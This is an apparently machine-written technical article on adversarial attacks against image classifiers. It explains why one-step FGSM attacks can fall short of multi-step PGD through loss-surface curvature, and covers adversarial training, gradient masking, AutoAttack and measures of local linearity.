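# Loss-surface curvature and the gap between one-step and multi-step attacks

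## One-step and multi-step attacks on image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. With image classifiers, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Adversarial attacks are algorithms that compute such alterations, and most use the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image. A one-step attack computes this gradient once and makes a single large change to the image. A multi-step attack makes many small changes and recomputes the gradient before each. On some classifiers the two attacks cause about the same number of errors, but on others the multi-step attack causes far more.

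The gap between one-step and multi-step attacks depends on the shape of the loss around each image. If the loss is close to linear there, its gradient barely changes near the image, so further steps add little. Researchers have therefore tried to train classifiers whose loss is nearly linear around each image, hoping to get the robustness that training on multi-step attacks provides without the computing time it takes.

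### Loss, input gradient and budget

A classifier takes an image $x$, a list of pixel values, and returns one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, $\ell = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The loss is near zero when the classifier gives the correct class almost all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. With ten classes, a uniform guess has a loss of about 2.3.

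Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The loss surface is the loss as a function of the image alone. Its gradient $\nabla_x \ell(x)$ has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation, which computes the weight gradients during training, can also compute this input gradient in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

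An attacker with no limits could replace the image with a different one, so researchers set a perturbation budget, epsilon ($\epsilon$), which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by as many as 8 of those levels, independently of the others. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) explains the smaller budget of 4/255 in the same way. The fraction comes from rescaling pixel values to run from 0 to 1, where 8/255 is about 0.031. A perturbation $\delta$ is within budget if $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$. The allowed images form a cube around the original, with sides of length $2\epsilon$ and as many dimensions as the image has pixel values.

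Three datasets recur in this literature. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. SVHN contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses a perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Budgets for SVHN vary more. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports SVHN experiments at every level from 1/255 to 12/255, and CIFAR-10 experiments up to 16/255.

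### The one-step attack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from replacing the loss surface with its first-order approximation. Write $g$ for the input gradient at $x$. Then

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

The attacker cannot change $\ell(x)$, so the task is to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every $|\delta_i| \le \epsilon$. The budget ties no pixel to any other, which means that each term can reach its own maximum separately. Where $g_i$ is positive the best choice is $\delta_i = +\epsilon$, and where it is negative the best choice is $\delta_i = -\epsilon$. The size of $g_i$ affects how much the attacker gains from that pixel, but has no bearing on what to do with it. The solution is therefore

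$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x)),$$

and the predicted rise in loss is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. No other perturbation within budget does better on the approximation, because $g_i\delta_i$ can never exceed $\epsilon|g_i|$. The sign appears because the budget is a cube. Had the limit been on the Euclidean length of $\delta$, the best move would have been along the gradient itself.

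*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method and explained why such small changes do so much damage. The budget caps the change to each pixel separately, but the effects on the loss add up across all the pixels. Suppose the 3,072 entries of the gradient on a CIFAR-10 image have an average size of 0.01. At a budget of 8/255, the predicted rise in the loss is $0.031 \times 3{,}072 \times 0.01$, or about 0.96, which would cut the probability of the correct class by a factor of 2.6. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero under the same linear approximation, because its contributions cancel on average.

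For logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the budget, because the loss depends on the image only through a linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images that FGSM had perturbed with a budget of 0.25. More generally, Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that FGSM is sure to find the worst perturbation if the input gradient is constant for all perturbations within the budget. Deep networks may not meet this condition, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more nonlinearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones.

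### The multi-step attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) applies the same idea repeatedly over shorter distances. (The name refers to descent on the negative loss; the attack climbs.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool. It has a step size $\alpha$ and a number of steps $K$, and runs as follows:

1. Draw a starting perturbation $\delta$ at random from the cube.
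2. Compute the input gradient at the current image, $x+\delta$.
3. Move every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign: $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x+\delta))$.
4. Project back into the budget by clipping every entry of $\delta$ to the interval from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, and keep the pixels themselves within their valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $K$ steps are done.

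To train on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used PGD with a budget of 8 levels and seven steps of 2 levels each. Each step is a small FGSM move from a new point, so it relies on the linear approximation across 2 levels, while FGSM relies on it across all 8. PGD can also change direction between steps when the gradient does.

Because PGD starts from a random point, an attacker can run it several times on one image and keep the worst result. Mądry and colleagues ran it 100,000 times on each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, far apart from one another, but with very similar losses. The group therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much worse perturbations than PGD does. The experiments support this conjecture but don't guarantee it. Finding the true maximum loss is NP-hard, so PGD, too, can only approximate it.

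An attack's compute can be measured by the number of gradients it needs. FGSM needs one input gradient per image, while PGD with $K$ steps needs $K$, or $K$ times $R$ with $R$ restarts. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) tested their models with 50 steps and 10 restarts, or 500 gradients per image.

A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under a named attack with a named budget. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the budget. For example, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist PGD, and it had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At 8/255, the same network's robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Robust accuracy is always an upper bound on accuracy against the strongest possible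 attack within the same budget, because a stronger attack might succeed on images where the tested one failed.

### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training uses attacks to produce training data. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem over the weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta, y; \theta) \right].$$

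The inner maximisation searches for the worst perturbation of each image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. In practice, an attack approximates the maximum. At every update, the training program attacks the current batch of images, computes the weight gradient on the perturbed images and takes an ordinary training step. Danskin's theorem justifies using this gradient when the loss is smooth and the maximiser is exact. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the procedure still lowers the adversarial loss steadily.

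The earliest version used a one-step attack. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images equally, and a handwritten-digit classifier's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD because they found that networks trained on FGSM with large budgets had no robustness to PGD. Researchers later named the sudden form of this failure catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes it as a drop in robustness to multi-step attacks to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while robustness to FGSM rises.

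Training on PGD examples is slow because the attack runs inside the training loop. Ordinary training computes one gradient per image per update. An input gradient takes about as much compute as a weight gradient, so training on $K$-step PGD takes roughly $K+1$ times as much, or eight times as much for seven steps. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) give this count in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, ordinary training took 780 minutes and seven-step adversarial training took 5,418, or 6.9 times as long. They also note that, on ImageNet, one earlier group had needed 53 GPUs and another 128.

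Wong and colleagues point out that one-step training needs two gradients per image, so an epoch of it is equivalent to two epochs of ordinary training. It should therefore run about four times as fast as seven-step training. Pan and Yao (2026) measured a similar speedup in *FastAT Benchmark*. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs took 1,996 seconds with FGSM and 6,954 seconds with PGD.

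The one-step run used less computation but produced a worse model. Its accuracy was 69.2% on clean images and 42.5% under fifty-step PGD, compared with 85.4% and 46.3% for the multi-step run. Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint from each run that did best against PGD on held-out images, so the one-step figures come from before any later collapse. The gap between the attacks matters in practice because most of PGD's extra computation would be unnecessary if FGSM produced equally harmful perturbations throughout training.

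### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

FGSM and PGD both follow the input gradient, so they can also agree because the gradient is useless and both fail. In gradient masking, gradients mislead attacks although harmful perturbations still exist. The term goes back to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which showed that examples built on a substitute model with useful gradients can still fool the masked model. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a defence as masking its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples.

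The scale of the logits alone can cause masking. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged but moves the softmax probability of the chosen class towards 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then shrinks towards zero on images the model classifies correctly, and if the constant is large enough, computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem. Its clean accuracy was 81.3%, and a strong multi-step attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered that only to 79.7%. A broader set of attacks lowered it to 40.2%.

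Masking was common among early defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They also listed warning signs of masking: a one-step attack beats a multi-step attack, which suggests that the multi-step attack is stuck; a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs, beats a white-box attack, which has full access to the weights; or random sampling finds errors where gradient-based attacks find none.

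Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make such failures harder to miss. It is a fixed set of four attacks that leaves the evaluator no parameters to tune:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with a loss that rescaling the logits cannot affect, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
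- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, using a linear approximation of the boundary between the correct class and each of nine others.
- Square Attack is a black-box random search that uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. Three of the attacks are gradient-based, and each of their runs has 100 iterations. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. A CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues held up comparatively well, with a robust accuracy of 44.0%.

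AutoAttack remains a popular benchmark (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026), and RobustBench ranks models by it. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey of that leaderboard has 75.3% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.6% clean accuracy. Robust models usually lose some clean accuracy. Across the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, Bunzel puts the average loss at 7.6 points relative to ordinary training of the same or a similar architecture.

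## Why a single gradient step can miss the worst perturbation

FGSM finds the best perturbation for a linear approximation of the loss. If the loss curves inside the budget, that perturbation can do much less damage than the approximation predicts, and another one can do far more. The next term of the expansion shows what the approximation leaves out:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta .$$

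Here $g^\top\delta$ is the sum $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$ from before, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives $H_{ij} = \partial^2\ell/\partial x_i\partial x_j$. For a CIFAR-10 image, $H$ is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. Each entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the slope for pixel value $i$ changes as pixel value $j$ changes, so the diagonal entries describe each pixel value's effect on its own slope and the others describe interactions between pixel values. FGSM computes its step from $g$ and does not use $H$.

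Write $s$ for the sign of the gradient, so that the FGSM perturbation is $\epsilon s$. The loss then changes by about

$$\epsilon\sum_i |g_i| + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\, s^\top H s .$$

Doubling the budget doubles the predicted rise in loss but quadruples the error in the prediction, so a network can look linear at 1/255 and strongly curved at 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that the linear approximation is more accurate for perturbations with a smaller Euclidean length, even when the largest change to any pixel is the same. FGSM changes every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$, so its perturbation has the greatest Euclidean length the budget allows.

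Under the second-order approximation, the gradient at the perturbed image is $g + H\delta$. If no entry of this gradient changes sign within the perturbation budget, moving any pixel value in its FGSM direction always raises the loss, regardless of the other pixels' values, so FGSM reaches the maximum. The signs cannot change if $|g_i| > \epsilon\sum_j |H_{ij}|$ for every $i$. Pixels with small gradient entries are the most likely to violate this condition, but FGSM moves them as far as the others.

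### Overshooting and going the wrong way

FGSM can choose a good direction and go too far along it. If $s^\top H s$ is negative, the slope along the FGSM direction falls as the attack proceeds, and the loss peaks at a fraction

$$t^* = \frac{\sum_i |g_i|}{\epsilon\,|s^\top H s|}$$

of the full step. When $t^*$ is less than 1, FGSM passes the peak and comes down the other side. A shorter step in the same direction would do more damage.

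Overshooting is easiest to see in networks that have gone through catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) compares perturbations of 20%, 60% and 100% of the FGSM length. Longer perturbations cause more errors on a robust model, but shorter ones cause more errors after catastrophic overfitting. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) calls this pattern decision boundary distortion, where the network classifies the image correctly at the maximum perturbation but wrongly at a smaller one.

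A single step can also go in the wrong direction. Some gradient entries change sign inside the budget, so the best perturbation moves those pixels the opposite way from FGSM. Changing the step length can't fix this because FGSM fixes all the signs at the start, whereas PGD can correct them at later steps. *SORA* treats the angle between the gradients of PGD's first two steps as a warning, since if they diverge, the first gradient no longer indicates where the attack will end up.

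An experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggests that the direction of the perturbation matters a great deal in training. FGSM perturbations always lie at corners of the cube of allowed images, while PGD perturbations can lie anywhere in it. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on ten-step PGD at 8/255, but moved every perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training and 0% for FGSM training run to the end. Training on corner perturbations is evidently good enough if the attack picks the right corners.

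### A two-variable example

Two pixel values are enough to produce both failures. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to them, in units of the budget, so that each lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the change in the loss is

$$a + 0.2\,b - c\,ab .$$

The constant $c$ sets the strength of the interaction between the two pixels. The gradient is $(1 - cb,\; 0.2 - ca)$, which equals $(1, 0.2)$ at the unmodified image for any value of $c$. FGSM therefore always moves to $(1, 1)$, with a predicted gain of 1.2.

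With $c = 1$, the actual gain at $(1, 1)$ is only 0.2. A multi-step attack that starts at the unmodified image and takes sign steps of 0.25 does much better:

| Step | Gradient before the step | Position after the step | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.24 |
| 2 | (0.75, −0.05) | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 |
| 3 | (1, −0.3) | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.89 |
| 4 | (1.25, −0.55) | (1, −0.5) | 1.40 |
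| 5 | (1.5, −0.8) | (1, −0.75) | 1.60 |
| 6 | (1.75, −0.8) | (1, −1) | 1.80 |

The multi-step attack starts with a small FGSM step, which increases $a$ enough to make the slope for $b$ negative. From the second step on, the attack moves $b$ in the opposite direction. It finishes at $(1, -1)$ with a gain of 1.8, which is the largest possible and nine times the gain from FGSM.

FGSM also overshoots here. Along the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the gain reaches its maximum of 0.36 at $(0.6, 0.6)$. Stopping there would improve on FGSM's gain of 0.2, but most of the shortfall comes from moving $b$ in the wrong direction.

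With $c = 0.1$, FGSM gains 1.1 at $(1, 1)$, the largest gain within the budget. In general the gain is $1.2 - c$ at $(1, 1)$ and $0.8 + c$ at $(1, -1)$, so the two corners tie at $c = 0.2$. At that same value, the slope for $b$, $0.2 - ca$, first reaches zero within the budget, at the edge where $a = 1$. For $c$ between 0.2 and 0.6, the loss still rises all the way to $(1, 1)$, so FGSM does not overshoot, but it goes to the wrong corner. Above 0.6 it also overshoots. FGSM therefore still finds the worst perturbation under some curvature, but fails once a gradient entry changes sign within the budget.

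### Curvature that does no harm

Some losses are strongly curved and still give FGSM no trouble. Take a linear classifier with two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and the logistic loss

$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad m = y\,(w^\top x + b),$$

where $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is now a constant offset, and the margin $m$ is positive when the classifier is right. The input gradient is $-y\,\sigma(-m)\,w$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The Hessian is $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\,ww^\top$, which is not zero, so the loss is curved. But as the image changes, only the positive factor $\sigma(-m)$ changes. The gradient grows or shrinks while pointing in the same direction, none of its entries changes sign, and FGSM finds the worst perturbation.

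The linear approximation can still predict the loss poorly. Suppose the margin is 2 and the budget allows FGSM to lower it by 4. The loss initially rises at a rate of $\sigma(-2)$, or about 0.12, per unit decrease in margin, so the linear approximation predicts a rise of 0.48. The actual rise is 2.0. A large first-order error therefore does not prove that a multi-step attack would find a worse perturbation, which matters for numerical measures of nonlinearity.

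### The gap on a trained network

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured the gap between the attacks on a ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10. They first attacked the network after ordinary training. They then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on adversarial examples and attacked it again. The examples came from DeepFool, a multi-step attack that repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as linear and moves towards it. At a budget of 4/255, the robust accuracies were:

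| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

On the undefended network, the gap between FGSM and twenty-step PGD is 37.8 percentage points. Someone who tested only with FGSM would conclude that the network withstood attack on more than a third of the images, when it withstood almost none. The gap arises because the gradients are informative over PGD's short steps but misleading over the length of an FGSM step. Gradient masking does not explain it, since PGD succeeds by following gradients of the same loss.

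After fine-tuning, the gap between one-step and multi-step attacks is 4.1 points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical because the network is more robust, yet also easier to fool in the sense that a simple attack now works nearly as well as a complex one. They attribute this to a large drop in the curvature of the loss around test images.

Fine-tuning also changed the direction of the curvature. The Hessian's eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction of greatest upward curvature. The average absolute cosine between this direction and the gradient rose from 0.43 before fine-tuning to 0.90 afterwards, while two random directions in a space of this size would give about 0.02. Much of the remaining curvature was therefore close to the harmless kind in the logistic example, which changes the gradient's length more than its direction. The accuracies don't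 show how many of FGSM's misses on the undefended network were overshoots and how many were steps in the wrong direction.

### Are networks too linear or too curved?

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples seems to contradict these results. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier accounts had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Designers favour near-linear components, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), because they make training easier. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, this near-linearity lets small changes to many pixels add up.

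"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives several kinds of evidence that models are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. One-step attacks, which need little computation, worked on many models. As a handwritten digit moved along the FGSM direction, the logits changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong classifications persisted over a wide range of step sizes. A radial basis function network, a strongly nonlinear model that responds only near particular points, misclassified 55.4% of FGSM digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. A network built from piecewise linear units made its mistakes with an average confidence of 97.6%. However, every model in the paper with enough quadratic units to resist attack had a high error rate on its own training data.

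Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined this hypothesis and concluded that linearity of the loss is "on the contrary, beneficial for robustness". The disagreement persists, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) credits the linear theory as foundational but argues that it does not easily explain why PGD beats FGSM.

Much of the contradiction goes away if one separates the size of the gradient from how much it changes. Goodfellow and colleagues argue from the gradient's size that FGSM can raise the loss by a very large amount, $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, even if the loss is exactly linear. The curvature results concern how much the gradient changes, which determines how far the loss can exceed this linear prediction.

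In the two-variable example, the worst gain is 1.8 with $c = 1$ and 1.2 with $c = 0$, so removing all the curvature lowers it by a third. A little curvature can even help the defender, since the worst gain is only 1.0 at $c = 0.2$. Dividing the linear loss at $c = 0$ by ten lowers the worst gain to 0.12, so a near-linear loss is robust only if its gradient is also small. A small gradient is not enough either, because a curved loss can start out flat and rise steeply within the budget, as happens in some cases of gradient masking. The robustness bounds derived by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore depend on both the gradient and the curvature.

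The two groups also looked at different functions, with Goodfellow and colleagues plotting logits and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measuring the loss. As the logistic example shows, a loss can curve even when the score it depends on is linear.

The studies also compared different networks. The linearity hypothesis is about why ordinary networks fail, and the curvature results are about what changes when a network becomes robust, so both claims can hold for the same undefended network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 94.9% for a normally trained ResNet-18, so FGSM at 4/255 lowers the accuracy of such a network by roughly 57 percentage points. The linear approximation is good enough to find an adversarial example for most images, but PGD finds examples for many of the rest.

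*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) supports parts of both views. For 100 CIFAR-10 test images, the study searched for the nearest boundary in each of up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as the number of directions increased, so adversarial examples fill large continuous regions, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued, rather than occurring as isolated points. The study also found flatter boundaries after adversarial training and a positive correlation between boundary curvature and vulnerability. These measurements concern the surface where two classes tie, which is related to the loss surface but distinct from it.

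Steadier gradients do not always mean a more robust network. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks on PGD examples from Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. He then attacked both with PGD at 0.1 and compared the gradients at successive steps. At the first step, the average cosine was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. Yet the network trained at 0.2 had slightly higher robust accuracy at 0.1 (75.3% against 73.0%) and far higher robust accuracy at 0.2 (68.2% against 8.4%). One small architecture on an easy dataset is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is a clear counterexample to ranking networks by gradient stability alone.

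### One gradient step on random networks

The linearity hypothesis has a mathematical proof for one class of networks. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks of the form

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\psi(w_j^\top x),$$

with $k$ hidden units and random, untrained weights. The function $\psi$ is the activation, each $a_j$ is 1 or −1, and the sign of $f(x)$ gives the predicted class. The input has $d$ entries and Euclidean length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical entry has a size of about 1.

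For smooth activations, the argument rests on three estimates, each of which holds with high probability:

- The output $f(x)$ stays within a constant range, however large $d$ is.
- The length of the gradient is also roughly constant.
- The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, in absolute value, is at most about $1/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors.

Over a distance $R$, the gradient can then change by at most about $R/\sqrt{d}$, which is small compared with the gradient as long as $R$ is well below $\sqrt{d}$. The attacker only has to move the output by a constant amount to change its sign, which takes a step of constant length along the gradient. The network is almost linear over such a short distance, so the step does change the sign. The perturbation is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's size, or 1.8% for an input with as many entries as a CIFAR-10 image.

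ReLU networks need a separate proof because their gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Bubeck and colleagues bound the total effect of these jumps when the network has somewhat more hidden units than inputs, but not exponentially many. In their experiments on one-hidden-layer networks, a single step changed the sign for every random input they tried once $d$ and $k$ exceeded 50. Deeper networks, with up to six hidden layers, behaved the same way at larger sizes.

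The theorem guarantees an adversarial example, but not the worst one in the budget. Its step follows the gradient, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient's sign. The theorem also covers shorter distances than the usual budgets. Changing every entry by a fixed $\epsilon$ gives a perturbation of length $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, which stays the same fraction of the input's length as $d$ grows. If the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image have a root mean square of 0.5, FGSM at 8/255 changes the image by about 6% of its length. This is more than three times $1/\sqrt{d}$, though the comparison is rough because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified. A network can be nearly linear out to its closest adversarial examples but noticeably curved by the edge of the budget.

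*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) later extended the one-step result to a broader class of activations. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022), Wang, Mianjy and colleagues extended it to trained two-layer ReLU networks whose weights have stayed very close to their random starting values (the lazy regime). They proved that with high probability every network in this regime has a robust error of at least 90% under perturbations of relative size about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In their experiments, robust accuracy rose as they allowed the weights to move further from the start. This is consistent with an exception Bubeck and colleagues note, that adversarial training can produce networks that resist one-step attacks, so we can infer little from near-linearity at random weights about the networks training may produce.

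### Near-linearity in robust networks

Bubeck and colleagues distinguish three scales around an input. At the microscopic scale, a ReLU network is exactly linear because no unit switches on or off. At the macroscopic scale, where perturbations are comparable in length to the input, the network can be very complicated. The mesoscopic scale lies between them and includes the typical distance to the nearest adversarial example.

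Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, built an attack on the assumption that trained networks are almost linear at the mesoscopic scale. The name stands for Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting. The targeted attacks in AutoAttack aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, but on ImageNet there are 999 wrong classes to choose from. For a linear classifier, the wrong class that takes the smallest perturbation to reach has the lowest value of

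$$\frac{\text{logit of the predicted class} - \text{logit of the wrong class}}{\text{length of the difference between their gradients}} .$$

The ratio divides the distance the attack has to cover by the speed at which it can cover it. MALT computes this ratio at the unmodified image for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and attacks the nine with the lowest values. On five robust ImageNet models, it lowered robust accuracy by 0.02 to 0.06 points more than AutoAttack did, in about a fifth of the time. The improvement is tiny, but the result shows that gradients at the original image predict well which classes an attack can reach.

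Melamed and colleagues also measured gradient change directly, on one robust CIFAR-100 model at 8/255 and one robust ImageNet model at 4/255. They divided the path from each image to the edge of the budget into 100 parts and compared the gradient at each point with the gradient at the start. It changed very little in random directions and more in the gradient's direction, as small deviations accumulated. The average change was nearly the same on both datasets, although the ImageNet inputs have almost fifty times as many entries. They read this as support for near-linearity, but the support is weaker than it may seem because their formal definition requires the relative change to shrink towards zero as the dimension grows.

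Their proof covers only two-layer networks with smooth activations, trained on data that lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. For these networks, moving the input perpendicular to the subspace barely changes the perpendicular component of the gradient. Earlier work had shown that adversarial examples exist in these perpendicular directions.

These results do not make FGSM sufficient. The measured networks were robust, and Melamed and colleagues note that the success of multi-step attacks shows standard classifiers are not entirely linear at this scale. MALT uses the linear approximation only to choose its nine target classes, then takes up to 100 gradient steps for each.

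## How to measure how nonlinear the loss is around an input

Running FGSM and PGD on the same images shows whether one gradient step is enough, but not how the loss bends, and PGD is slow to run during training. Researchers therefore also measure the loss surface directly. Some measures describe the surface at the image, while others sample random directions or follow an attack. The measures also differ in whether they include changes in the gradient's length or only in its direction.

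The cost of a measure depends mostly on the number of forward and backward passes through the network.

### The curvature profile

The curvature profile is the sorted list of eigenvalues of the input Hessian $H$. Each eigenvalue is the second derivative of the loss in the direction of its eigenvector. The eigenvalue is positive where the loss bends upwards in that direction, negative where it bends downwards and zero where it is straight.

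For a CIFAR-10 image, $H$ has more than nine million entries, but there is a way to multiply it by a vector without computing them first. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare the gradients at two nearby points:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_x \ell(x+hz) - \nabla_x \ell(x)}{h} .$$

Each product of $H$ with a vector needs one new gradient, plus the gradient at $x$, which all the products share. Recovering the whole matrix takes one product per pixel value, or 3,073 forward and backward passes for a single image. Summaries of the eigenvalue profile need fewer gradients. Power iteration, which multiplies a vector by $H$ repeatedly until its direction settles, gives the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the average of $\|Hz\|^2$ over random vectors $z$ with standard normal entries. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated this sum from 100 such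 vectors, which takes 101 gradients.

Shrinking the step $h$ to zero, as an exact derivative requires, does not work well for ReLU networks, because their logits are piecewise linear functions of the image. The second derivatives of the logits are zero within each piece, and the logits bend only at the kinks between pieces, where a unit switches on or off. The exact Hessian of the loss would miss every kink and include only the curvature added by the softmax and the logarithm, which with ten classes gives at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, all positive.

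Suppose a function of one variable is flat up to 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 1. Its exact second derivative at 0 is 0. The finite-difference estimate is also 0 for $h = 0.4$, but it is 1 for $h = 1$ and 0.5 for $h = 2$. The choice of $h$ therefore sets the scale of the measurement, and a sensible scale is the distance an attack covers. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an FGSM step at 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 1.7, so if $z$ has length 1, $h$ would have to be about 1.7 to cover that distance.

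The most important thing the profile leaves out is the gradient. FGSM fails when curvature is large enough to change the sign of a gradient entry, so it can work on one image and fail on another with the same eigenvalues. The eigenvalues also depend on the pixel scale. Storing pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides each one by 65,025.

### The local linearity measure

Qin and colleagues measure the largest error that the linear approximation makes anywhere in the budget:

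$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left| \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x) \right| .$$

This local linearity measure, $\gamma$, has the same units as the loss, so it can be used to bound how much an attack raises the loss. No perturbation can raise the loss by more than $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i| + \gamma$, which is the rise that the gradient predicts for FGSM plus the largest possible error. FGSM raises the loss by at least $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i| - \gamma$. It therefore falls short of the worst perturbation by at most $2\gamma$, so if $\gamma$ is small, a multi-step attack cannot reach a much higher loss than FGSM. A large $\gamma$ does not imply a large gap, because the error may occur where it makes no difference to the attack.

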